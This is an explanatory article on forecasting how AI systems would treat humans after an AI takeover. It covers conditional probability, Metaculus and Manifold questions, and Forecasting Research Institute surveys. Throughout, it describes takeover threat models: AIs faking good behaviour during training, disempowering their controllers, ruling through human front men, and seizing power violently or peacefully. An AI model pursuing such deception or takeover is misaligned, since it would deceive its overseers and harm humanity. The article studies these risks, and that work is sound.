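# Forecasting how AI would treat humans after an AI takeover

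## What is being forecast, and how conditional questions work

Forecasts of how AI would treat humans after an AI takeover estimate what would happen to people if AI systems seized control of the world. The forecaster assumes the takeover has happened and assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as everyone dying, most people dying, or people living on under some arrangement they did not choose. Whether a takeover will happen at all is a separate and better-known question. The two are easy to confuse, and some of the disagreement over the numbers comes from people answering different questions.

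### Takeover, and what could follow it

Here an AI takeover means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions end up with effectively all power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, gives the standard account of how this could happen. AIs become able to outsmart humans, and their goals do not match human interests. They may prefer a world they fully control, so they may choose to disempower the people trying to control them. The cleverer ones might fake good behaviour during training until they can safely stop.

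The definition leaves out the case in which a few people use obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a separate danger, because everyone else's fate then depends on what the AI's owners want. Forecasts of AI motives are not much help in predicting how a human dictator would behave. It is less clear how to classify an AI that someone deliberately turns against humanity, as the creators of ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after GPT-4 launched. Such an AI would defy the company that trained the underlying model but obey the person who last gave it instructions, so a careful forecast question has to specify which of them counts as the developer. Forecasters draw these boundaries differently. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, precisely defines both takeover and death.

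The worst known outcome is extinction, in which no humans are left, although some forecasting questions count a population below 5,000 as extinct. Mass death with survivors covers anything from a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity to one that kills nearly everybody. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson explained why the distinction matters even when the death tolls are nearly the same. Extinction also removes every later generation, while a remnant can rebuild. He assumed, as a reference point, that a hundred people living close together would be enough, partly because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. He estimated that they could get back to today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years.

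Hanson had disasters like wars, plagues and earthquakes in mind, though. After an AI takeover, the AIs would still be in control, and survivors could rebuild only as far as the AIs let them. The hope of rebuilding, which makes a remnant so valuable in his chapter, is therefore much weaker here.

Other outcomes leave most people alive. In confinement, AIs restrict humans to a limited space or way of life, much as people keep animals in a reserve. In comfortable disempowerment, humans live well, possibly far better than today, but have no real say over what happens to the world. Either outcome is permanent disempowerment if humans never regain control over their collective future. In outcomes worse than death, people stay alive but suffer so much that dying would have been better for them. The probability of extinction alone doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among these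 outcomes. A 40% chance of extinction is a very different forecast if the other 60% is comfortable disempowerment than if it is outcomes worse than death.

The outcomes can also follow one another. Suppose people live comfortably for thirty years and then die because growing AI-run industry has ruined the conditions they need to live. They would count as survivors under a question with a ten-year limit but as dead under one with a hundred-year limit. So a forecast without a deadline is hard to interpret.

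Some forecasters prefer to give expected fatalities, which is the average share of living people who die across all outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, if a forecaster gave a 30% chance that everyone dies, a 20% chance that half of humanity dies and a 50% chance that nobody dies, expected fatalities would be 40%, although the chance of extinction would be 30%.

### The arithmetic of a condition

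Mathematicians write P(A | B) for the probability of A supposing that B holds, and they define it like this:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The numerator is the probability that A and B both happen. Dividing it by P(B) gives the share of worlds with B in which A also happens.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 equally likely futures contain an AI takeover, and humanity goes extinct in 80 of those 200. Then P(takeover) is 2%, P(extinction and takeover) is 0.8%, and P(extinction | takeover) is 0.8% divided by 2%, or 40%. If takeover were ten times rarer, occurring in only 20 futures, and 8 of those ended in extinction, the joint probability would fall to 0.08% but the conditional probability would still be 40%.

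Thinking a takeover very unlikely is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think people would probably survive one. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives a real example from a site where people bet internet points. Traders gave a 5% chance that NATO would declare a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, and a 6% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. If there were a no-fly zone, they put the chance of a launch at 18%. The chance of both was only 0.9% (0.05 × 0.18), but the conditional chance of a launch was three times the unconditional one. The same numbers imply about a 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone, which is the remaining 5.1% (6% − 0.9%) divided by the 95% chance of no declaration.

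If a source publishes both a chance of AI takeover and a chance of extinction from AI, a reader can divide the second by the first to estimate the chance of extinction given a takeover. This works only if both figures share a deadline and the extinction figure counts only extinctions that come with a takeover. When the chance of takeover is small, small errors in it also change the result a lot. For example, if the chance of both takeover and extinction is 0.8%, the conditional probability is 80% when the chance of takeover is 1%, but 27% when it is 3%.

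### A takeover is evidence about the AI

The AIs that seize power are not a random sample of the AIs that developers might build, so it is a mistake to estimate P(extinction | takeover) by asking how a typical advanced AI would treat people once in charge.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a powerful AI will care about people to some degree and a 40% chance that it will not care at all. She also thinks an uncaring AI would have a 30% chance of seizing power, and a caring one only a 5% chance.

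| Kind of AI | Chance beforehand | Chance that it would take over | Chance of both | Chance once a takeover has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 60% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Uncaring | 40% | 30% | 12% | 80% |

The total chance of takeover is 15%, of which 3 percentage points come from the case where the AI cares about people. Learning that a takeover happened therefore lowers the chance that the AI cares about people from 60% to 20%. Suppose a caring AI in control would wipe out humanity with probability 10%, and an uncaring one with probability 70%. The chance of extinction given a takeover is then 58%, but the forecaster would get 34% if she forgot to update on the takeover.

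The size of the update depends on the gap between the 5% and the 30%. If caring AIs would seize power 20% of the time, the chance that the AI cares would fall only from 60% to 50%. So the main dispute is over how much friendly motives reduce an AI's chance of seizing power. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes the view that an AI whose final goals correspond to human goals will not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with its goals.

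That seems about right for an AI that fully shares human goals, and a takeover would almost rule out such an AI. It is much less clear for an AI that cares slightly, one that would spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive and use the rest for other goals. Such an AI has nearly as much to gain from taking over as one that doesn't care about people at all. An AI might even take over because it cares about people and thinks they govern themselves badly. A takeover is therefore strong evidence against full alignment but weaker evidence against slight caring, which may be enough for humans to survive.

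Besides updating on the AI's motives, a forecaster who learns of a takeover also learns that the AI was strong enough to win, and perhaps that developers were in a hurry or that states were at war.

### "If this happens" and "if we made this happen"

A conditional forecast describes what to expect on observing that B has happened, not the effect of bringing B about. If P(A | B) is 0.9, anyone who observes B should expect A with 90% probability. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, points out that P(A | B) does not determine the chance of A for somebody who does B, which is usually written P(A | do(B)).

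*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives an example of an imaginary law that affects sales of Crocs. Without the law, sales have a 5% chance of exceeding a certain level. The law would raise that chance by either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability, and the president will commission a study and sign only if the increase is 5 points. A market conditional on the law passing should therefore stand at 10%, but signing the law without the study would give a chance of only 9% on average. The one-point difference comes from the president signing only when the larger effect is found, not from the law itself.

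The takeover example has the same structure. The 58% is the chance of extinction once the forecaster learns that an AI has seized power, which is the figure people need when planning for life after an AI coup. The 34% is the chance of extinction if someone picked an AI at random from the forecaster's original mix and gave it control of the world. A government tempted to hand power to AI systems voluntarily would need a figure like the 34%.

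A conditional probability can also differ from a causal effect because the two events share a common cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical market in which Hillary Clinton winning the presidency and the United States suffering a nuclear attack both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea, and electing her does nothing to cause the attack. There is a 1/7 chance that both happen. Dividing by her chance of winning gives a 1/3 chance of an attack if she wins, which makes electing her look dangerous even though it isn't the cause. Dynomight allows that the no-fly zone example could be similar, with the declaration only revealing that NATO's leaders are aggressive, though the more obvious reading, that the zone itself leads to clashes, is probably right.

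A great-power war could confound a takeover forecast. It might kill hundreds of millions of people and also give AI systems the chance to take over. P(mass death | takeover) would then be high even if the AIs never harmed anybody. Dynomight's most reliable solution to this kind of problem is to sometimes decide at random whether the condition occurs, so that it carries no hidden information. This would be unacceptable for takeovers because it would mean deliberately causing some.

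### Why these questions resist scoring

Forecasters earn trust by making many predictions and having them checked against what happens. That is very hard to do for predictions about life after a takeover.

One obstacle is that the condition may never occur. Metaculus, a site that scores people's forecasts, handles conditional forecasts in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that each pair joins a parent question (the condition) to a child question (the outcome), and forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In the launch example, the community gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus scores the matching half and annuls the other, closing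 it without a score. Betting markets do the equivalent by returning the stakes.

A question that is conditional on an AI takeover will probably be annulled. If the chance of a takeover before the deadline is 2%, there is a 98% chance that the forecasts will never be scored, in which case a forecaster who answered 5% does exactly as well as one who answered 95%. Forecasters therefore have little reason to work hard on their answers.

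If an AI takeover ends in human extinction, nobody will be left to resolve the question or collect winnings. In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson calls this an obvious problem for speculative markets. It also biases answers toward "no", because people can collect on a bet about extinction after a takeover only if a takeover occurred and somebody survived, and in all those cases the correct answer is no. A contract that pays $1 for extinction is therefore worth nothing to a trader who cares only about money, even if she believes extinction is 90% likely. Likewise, a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0%. People may well answer honestly anyway, but the scoring gives them no incentive to do so.

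If humans were confined or comfortably disempowered, someone would at least be alive to check the outcome. But it is doubtful that a forecasting site would still be running, or that its points, or even dollars, would be worth having. People would also have to recognise that a takeover had happened. If an AI ruled through human front men, they might argue about that for years. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are too uncertain to call, and wording like "effectively all power" could easily lead to that result.

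### Proposed remedies

Hanson proposed solving the payout problem by trading something that keeps its value until very near the end. *Refuge Markets* describes a shelter, perhaps hidden in a mine, with years of food and eighty residents, forty of them expert hunter-gatherers. A ticket gives its holder a place there for a set period. If traders feared a disaster in that period, the price would rise. Tickets valid only after some event, such as a diplomatic break between the United States and Russia, would give conditional forecasts.

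*Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that the shelter has to offer some protection against the disaster, the holder has to reach it alive, and the people at the door have to keep honouring tickets. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* adds that a rational bettor on an existential disaster still makes money only if the disaster happens. Shelter tickets look especially ill-suited to an AI takeover, because a mine protects against fallout, but it is hard to see it protecting against an intelligent opponent that wants the people inside dead and knows where the mines are.

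In a simpler arrangement, the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. This lets people bet on doom, but the terms reflect the overall chance of doom and the chance that the pessimist defaults. They give no separate information about what would follow a takeover.

A resolution council is a person or panel with the authority to settle an ambiguous question by judgement. Metaculus uses councils for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% on the site in impact, and it may choose a substitute if a member is unavailable. A council could decide whether AIs hold effective power, or whether life under them counts as confinement, which no published statistic is likely to settle. It could also judge counterfactuals, such as what a particular AI system would have done with fewer restraints. However, a council could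 not resolve a question after human extinction, because no members or substitutes would be alive, and a council under AI rule may not be free to answer honestly.

Another approach is to ask people who will know more. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct …* is a play-money market whose creator promises to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and even superintelligences in 2100. Respondents will judge what probability people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The market stood at 38%. One commenter objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, because the poll can take place only if humanity avoids the disaster. Another replied that people have managed to estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile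 Crisis without enormous hindsight bias. Even if they have, those estimates also come only from survivors, and nobody can check them against worlds in which the crisis went badly.

Forecasts could be scored before any takeover happens. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more about it. Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods* discusses questions that close once forecasters converge past some threshold. Under such a scheme, a forecaster in 2026 could earn a score by predicting the 2030 consensus on P(extinction | takeover).

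Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by rewarding forecasters for agreement between groups. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the true answer, or plain introspection. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate reports than introspection and slightly less accurate reports than scoring against the true answer, though the second difference was not significant. This is encouraging, but the comparison needed questions with known answers. A second study applied the method to outcomes that nobody could observe, so the researchers could demonstrate how to run it but could not check its accuracy.

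Rewarding agreement encourages effort and discourages posturing, but it does not reward forecasters for being right when everyone else is wrong. If the experts of 2030 share a mistaken theory of how AIs acquire their motives, the prize goes to whoever predicts that the experts will hold that theory.

A more modest approach is to score the questions that can be resolved. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 170 people, half superforecasters and half subject experts, to debate 59 questions about long-run dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. The paper treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard on biological catastrophe, partly because of the participants' track records and incentives. Accuracy about 2030 is a fair sign that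 a person is careful with numbers, but it can't establish whether that skill carries over to forecasting the aftermath of an event that has never happened.

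## Questions on Metaculus and Manifold about deaths, extinction and happiness

In October 2018 Tamay, a Metaculus user, began posting a series of questions about how many people a global disaster would kill and what would cause it, named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. In one question, forecasters assume that AI has already caused a catastrophe and estimate the chance that it kills nearly everyone. The series does not mention AI takeovers, but this question is about as close as the site's long-running questions come to the aftermath of one.

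### The Ragnarök chain

Tamay (2018) asked in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* whether the world's population would fall by at least 10% in any five-year period. Any cause counts, including war and disease. In late October 2025, the community prediction, roughly the median forecast, was 35%, and 413 people had made forecasts.

In June 2026, the forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened, with 468 forecasters taking part. AI counts as the cause only if the catastrophe results mainly from somebody deploying AI systems.

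The most relevant question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), opened in January 2019. Forecasters estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the human population by 95% or more. The rules require the population to fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within twenty-five. A 95% fall from today's population of about eight billion would leave about 400 million people. The latest forecast was 30%, with just over 300 forecasters.

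Multiplying the three gives the chance that AI wipes out nearly everyone this century:

P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(95% fall | AI catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6%. The three forecasts come from different dates and partly different people, so the decimal means little.

Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median answers don't show. When Metaculus had 394 forecasters on the catastrophe question, the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 67%. The range on Metaculus was 13% to 54% for AI as the cause and 13% to 86% for the 95% fall. Multiplying the low ends of all three ranges gives 0.3%, and multiplying the high ends gives 31%.

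Metaculus also computes an aggregate that gives more weight to people with good track records. In September 2023 this aggregate gave a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of a 95% fall in population caused by AI, which implies a 55% chance (3.39/6.16) that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. A year later the ordinary community predictions implied an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 68% chance that it would kill nearly everyone. So people with better records seem to have thought an AI catastrophe much less likely, but only a little less likely to kill nearly everyone if it happened.

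### The fall from 68% to 30%

The forecast on Tamay's question about the 95% fall later dropped from 68%. The question had 226 forecasters in October 2024. Metaculus showed 57% with 230 forecasters in December, then 45% with 241 and 26% with 299. By late October 2025 the forecast had risen to 30%, with 304 forecasters. The 45% and 26% readings are undated, but this order is probably right because the number of forecasters usually grows.

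The drop from 68% to 57% is odd because the number of forecasters rose by only four, yet the mean answer fell from 60% to 55.5%. Even if four newcomers had all answered 0%, the mean would have fallen only to about 59%. Some of the earlier forecasters must have lowered or withdrawn their answers, unless Metaculus gave recent answers more weight.

Nobody seems to have documented a reason for the overall fall, but the split in opinion probably made it easier. At the time of the 45% reading, a quarter of the answers were at 13% or below and another quarter were at 86% or above. If few answers lay near the middle, a modest number of people changing sides could have moved the median a long way. Forecasters may also have started to picture smaller AI catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills one person in eight, but this is a guess.

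Multiplying the October 2024 figures in the chain gives 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68, or 7.5%. The estimate has since fallen by about two thirds, mostly because the forecast on the 95% question fell. The forecast chance of a catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 35%. A forecast that more than halves within a year for no known reason is a poor basis for preferring 30% to, say, 50%.

### Mass death is a different condition from takeover

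The 95% question's condition is a bigger problem than the instability. Forecasters assume that AI has caused the population to fall by at least a tenth, so their forecasts exclude every takeover in which AIs seize power without killing many people. The forecasts may also cover disasters without a takeover, such as an AI system badly mishandling a war.

For example, suppose that across many possible futures there are 100 AI catastrophes, 50 of which involve a takeover, and that 25 of the takeovers and 5 of the other catastrophes kill 95% of humanity. The right answer to the Metaculus question is then 30%, regardless of how many bloodless takeovers there also are. But the chance that a takeover kills 95% of humanity is 50% (25 out of 50) if there are no bloodless takeovers, and 5% (25 out of 500) if there are 450.

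So the 30% could be much too low or much too high as an estimate of what follows a takeover, depending largely on whether AIs would have to kill a lot of people to win. Someone who expects AIs to gain power through persuasion, money and people's growing dependence on them should think 30% is too high.

The five-year rule also excludes slow declines in population. Suppose AIs kept people in reserves and allowed so few births that the population shrank by 2% a year. The population would fall by 9.6% in any five years, so the decline would never count as a catastrophe, even though it would reach about 95% after 150 years.

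### Do the direct extinction forecasts contradict the chain?

*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is an older and far more popular Metaculus question that covers extinction from any cause. It drew about 1,700 forecasters, and the community prediction in autumn 2025 was 1%. In a user vote, the top factor raising the risk was a smarter-than-human AI with the goal of wiping out humanity.

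This 1% can be consistent with the Ragnarök chain, although some readers have taken the gap between them as a sign that Metaculus contradicts itself. The chain stops at a point where up to 400 million people may still be alive. On another Metaculus question, which covers the remaining step, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million by 2100. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives about 0.6%, which is below the 1%. The chain of October 2024 would have given 1.7% from AI alone, which is harder to reconcile with 1% for all causes together.

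Forecasters also gain no points for correctly predicting extinction, but 400 million survivors could still settle the 95% question. The direct forecast may therefore be too low compared with the chain.

*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) got a community prediction of 2% from 76 forecasters, which fits less well with the other two forecasts. If AI has a 2.6% chance of cutting the population by 95% and a 2% chance of cutting it below 5,000, then about three quarters of the disasters that reach 95% go on to kill almost all of the remaining 400 million people. Yet the 22% forecast implies that a population below 400 million would usually still exist twenty years later. The question belongs to a set that grew out of a study of AI risk, and Manifold ran a market on conditions that experts in that study had found informative.

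These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. A few thousand people might usually survive. Or an AI that had killed 95% of humanity might be much more likely to kill the rest than a nuclear war would be, and the 22% has to cover both. Metaculus also rounds its figures, and if the 2% were really 1.5%, the share would drop from three quarters to 57%. The groups of 44 and 76 forecasters are small and may hardly overlap, and probably few people considered all the forecasts together.

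The second explanation matters most for takeovers. The 22% is an average over every way humanity could lose 95% of its members. In most of those cases nobody is hunting the survivors, but somebody might be after an AI takeover, so it would be a mistake to apply the 22% to takeovers unchanged.

### Five years after AGI

In July 2024 Metaculus opened 33 questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The questions are conditional on AGI arriving, whoever ends up controlling it.

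will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, had 142 forecasters in October 2025 and a community prediction of 2%. In 2026 Metaculus showed 1%, with 168 forecasters. The 2% sat awkwardly beside the 1% for extinction from any cause before 2100. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive well before 2095, then extinction within five years of AGI can't be much more likely than extinction by 2100. Rounding could account for the difference, and the later 1% removes it.

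Most of the remaining questions in the set are about survivors. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) explains that forecasters assume AGI has not caused extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. Their median forecast for the number of biological humans was 8.79 billion, slightly more than today, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 8.4 to 9.28 billion. They also gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available.

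*Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (will_aldred, 2024), a Metaculus question, is the closest thing to a forecast of how people would fare. An early forecast was 5.62, with 32 forecasters. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 5.18, with 49 forecasters and a middle range of 4.51 to 6.58. If the score is on the usual 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale, where the world average has recently been about 5.5, forecasters expect people to be slightly less happy than they are now.

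It is hard to learn anything about takeovers from this forecast, because it mixes worlds in which AGI obeys people with worlds in which it has seized power, and a median is not very sensitive to what happens in the unlikely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a takeover that leaves people miserable, then decides that the same takeover would leave them blissfully happy. With a spread of answers like the one on Metaculus, her median would rise by only about half a point. Deaths also do not lower the score, so a takeover that killed most of humanity and left the survivors contented would count as a happy world.

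A 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI is compatible with a noticeably higher chance of eventual extinction. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), 71 forecasters estimated when the last human would die if AI does cause extinction. Their median was February 2046, and the middle half of the distribution ran from May 2033 to 2086. An earlier median, from 66 forecasters, was March 2046. If AGI arrives around 2030, the five-year window closes in about 2035, and these forecasters put most of the probability after that.

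Metaculus also has a median date of April 2036 for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century. That is about ten years before the median date in the extinction question, but the gap doesn't measure how long people would survive after a catastrophe began. The 2036 date covers catastrophes that stop well short of extinction, and the extinction question allows for disasters as late as the 2200s. The longer window alone would make the extinction median later, even if every extinction took only hours.

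*'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the set, suggested that readers could basically defer to the community on short-term geopolitical questions, but should look at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to certain long-term ones. Its author put the chance of doom at around 60%. By autumn 2025 the extinction and happiness questions had only 11 comments each, so there was little reasoning to examine.

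### A market with the condition reversed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction, set up the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which traders assume that things go well and bet on the reason. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible future with AGI and people alive at the time don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

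In March 2026, the most popular reason, at 17%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. The next most popular were that aligning AI is easier than Yudkowsky expects, at 15%, and that AIs successfully do the alignment research themselves, at 13%.

Traders gave a combined 4.1% to two options in which nobody managed to align the AI. In one, at 3%, the AI's strange motives happen to produce a universe full of cheerful life and an okay outcome for existing humans. In the other, at 1.1%, some very clever idea, perhaps involving simulations or acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate), gets an otherwise unalignable AGI to put the galaxies to good use.

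This does not mean that humans have a 4% chance of an okay outcome after a takeover. The 4.1% is the share of okay outcomes that come from an unaligned AI. Treating those cases as the takeovers that end well, the figure of interest is

P(okay | takeover) = P(takeover | okay) × P(okay) / P(takeover)

and the market supplies only the first term on the right. Someone who gives a 50% chance to an okay outcome and a 10% chance to a takeover would get 0.041 × 0.5 / 0.1, or about 20%. Someone as gloomy as Yudkowsky might put an okay outcome at 20% or less. With 20% for that and 60% for a takeover, the same market price gives 1.4%.

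Even the correct conditional probability of an okay outcome after a takeover would be at best a lower bound on the probability that people survive one. For example, an AI might let everybody live in comfort on Earth and fill the rest of the reachable universe with something worthless. Nobody would have died, but the outcome would fall far below the 20% bar, so it would not count as okay.

Yudkowsky also warns that a long list of ways for things to go well can make a good outcome look likelier than it is, because people tend to give a possibility more probability when they see it split into many separate stories. He listed this error as one of the options, and traders gave it a 3% probability. The same bias could distort how traders divide probability among the reasons. Most of the options are ways for humans to succeed at alignment or buy time for it, while only two involve unaligned AI,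 and the 4.1% may be too low for that reason alone.

One advantage of the reversed condition is that someone would be alive to collect the winnings. Traders may still disagree about which reason was correct and whether the future reached 20% of its potential value. In a separate market, Manifold traders gave a 29% chance that his okay-outcome market would end without an answer.

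## The Forecasting Research Institute's studies of AI catastrophe and loss of government

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, recruits its forecasters and in several projects has had them argue with each other for weeks. People on Metaculus and Manifold, by contrast, pick their own questions and rarely explain their answers. The Institute's forecasts of AI catastrophe have mostly been about deaths, and it has found questions about control much harder to write.

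### The tournament of 2022

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It ended with forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could also win prizes for written arguments that made other people more accurate. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* tells it, the hope was that the two groups would converge on good predictions, and they didn't. Their median forecasts for AI were far apart:

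| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Any sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, so dividing the last row by the one above it gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. This is 25% for the experts (3/12) and about 18% for the superforecasters (0.38/2.13). The experts thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups look fairly close on how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

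It is possible that hardly anyone in the tournament believed either figure. The median catastrophe forecast and the median extinction forecast can come from different people, and dividing one by the other does not give the median person's conditional forecast. Three invented experts show how far apart the two can be:

| Expert | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
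| Ana | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| Ben | 12% | 1% | 8% |
| Chloe | 30% | 24% | 80% |
| Median | 12% | 3% | 75% |

Dividing the medians gives 25% again, although two of the three experts think an AI catastrophe would very probably kill everyone. Dividing the medians can also give too high a figure. If Ana had answered 4% and 4%, Ben 12% and 0.6%, and Chloe 60% and 3%, the medians would still be 12% and 3%, but the median conditional forecast would be 5%. The right method is to divide each person's forecasts first and then take the median.

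Participants who doubted that AI would kill everyone argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate extermination, but a much weaker one against people dying as a side effect, for example because AI-run industry overheated the planet, since that could kill people without anyone having to find them.

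The very small percentages may be unreliable. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to 1 in 15 million, depending on how it phrased the question and which example probabilities it gave. Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common among effective altruists. Some participants also complained about low effort. One remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

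### Newer forecasts from the institute

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel's May and June 2026 survey used the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Rapid progress means AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, while slow progress means AI is just a capable assistant.

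This time the institute divided each expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe by the same expert's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median forecasts were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, so dividing the medians happens to give 67% as well.

Combining the 10% and the 2% into one forecast would require the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a figure of 23% from the panel, but the panellists were predicting what share of them would later pick the rapid scenario as the best match for reality, which is not the same as the scenario's probability. The institute corrected its report on this point after readers objected.

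In one survey, tournament superforecasters had also raised their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But powerful AI may stay under human control, so neither this 1% nor the panel's 10% can be used as a forecast of what would follow a takeover.

### Sceptics and worried experts spend eight weeks together

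In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts worried about AI. Members of the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. They read background material, held video calls and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by about 2030 would change their minds the most.

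The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

"Existential catastrophe" had a narrow meaning here. It covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which had to begin before 2100 and take one of two forms:

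- the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, to check whether the strict definition obscured much of the disagreement. The median worried expert gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%, so the groups still disagreed widely.

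If nearly all existential catastrophes begin with deaths on that scale, the worried group's medians imply a 63% chance (20/32) that such mass death leads to extinction or permanent collapse. The sceptics' medians imply 12%. These are again ratios of medians, and the institute did not specify AI as the cause of the deaths in its account of the check. Still, the difference fits one of the disagreements the institute identified, over whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

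### Ryan Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, who has published his own estimate of deaths after a takeover, objected to the definition, guessing that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He expects the economy to grow enormously under AI control, and whoever is in power to keep some humans alive. He gave five scenarios in which humanity loses control of its future but the definition isn't met. The table applies the institute's two tests and the tournament's 10% threshold to these scenarios, assuming a population of about eight billion.

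| Greenblatt's scenario | Extinction or permanent collapse? | Over 60% dead in five years? | Over 10% dead in five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs take over violently, killing hundreds of millions or billions, but many people survive on a tiny share of resources | No | Only if about five billion die | Only if about 800 million die |
| AIs gain control of a powerful country and slowly extend their influence, without ever having a good reason for mass killing | No | No | No |
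| AIs win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the power and resources | No | No | No |
| AIs keep humans alive for purposes of their own, such as gloating or forcing them to do things | No | No, unless many die first | No, unless many die first |
| AIs kill nearly everyone, preserve some people by freezing them, and later restore the population | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second scenario, the AIs initially spare people because killing them would offend human allies the AIs still need. By the time they no longer need these allies, they are so powerful that killing people would gain them nothing. Greenblatt accepts that people may not find this scenario or the third one very bad, since everyone alive could live a full life. He counts both as existential catastrophes because humanity loses nearly all of its long-run potential.

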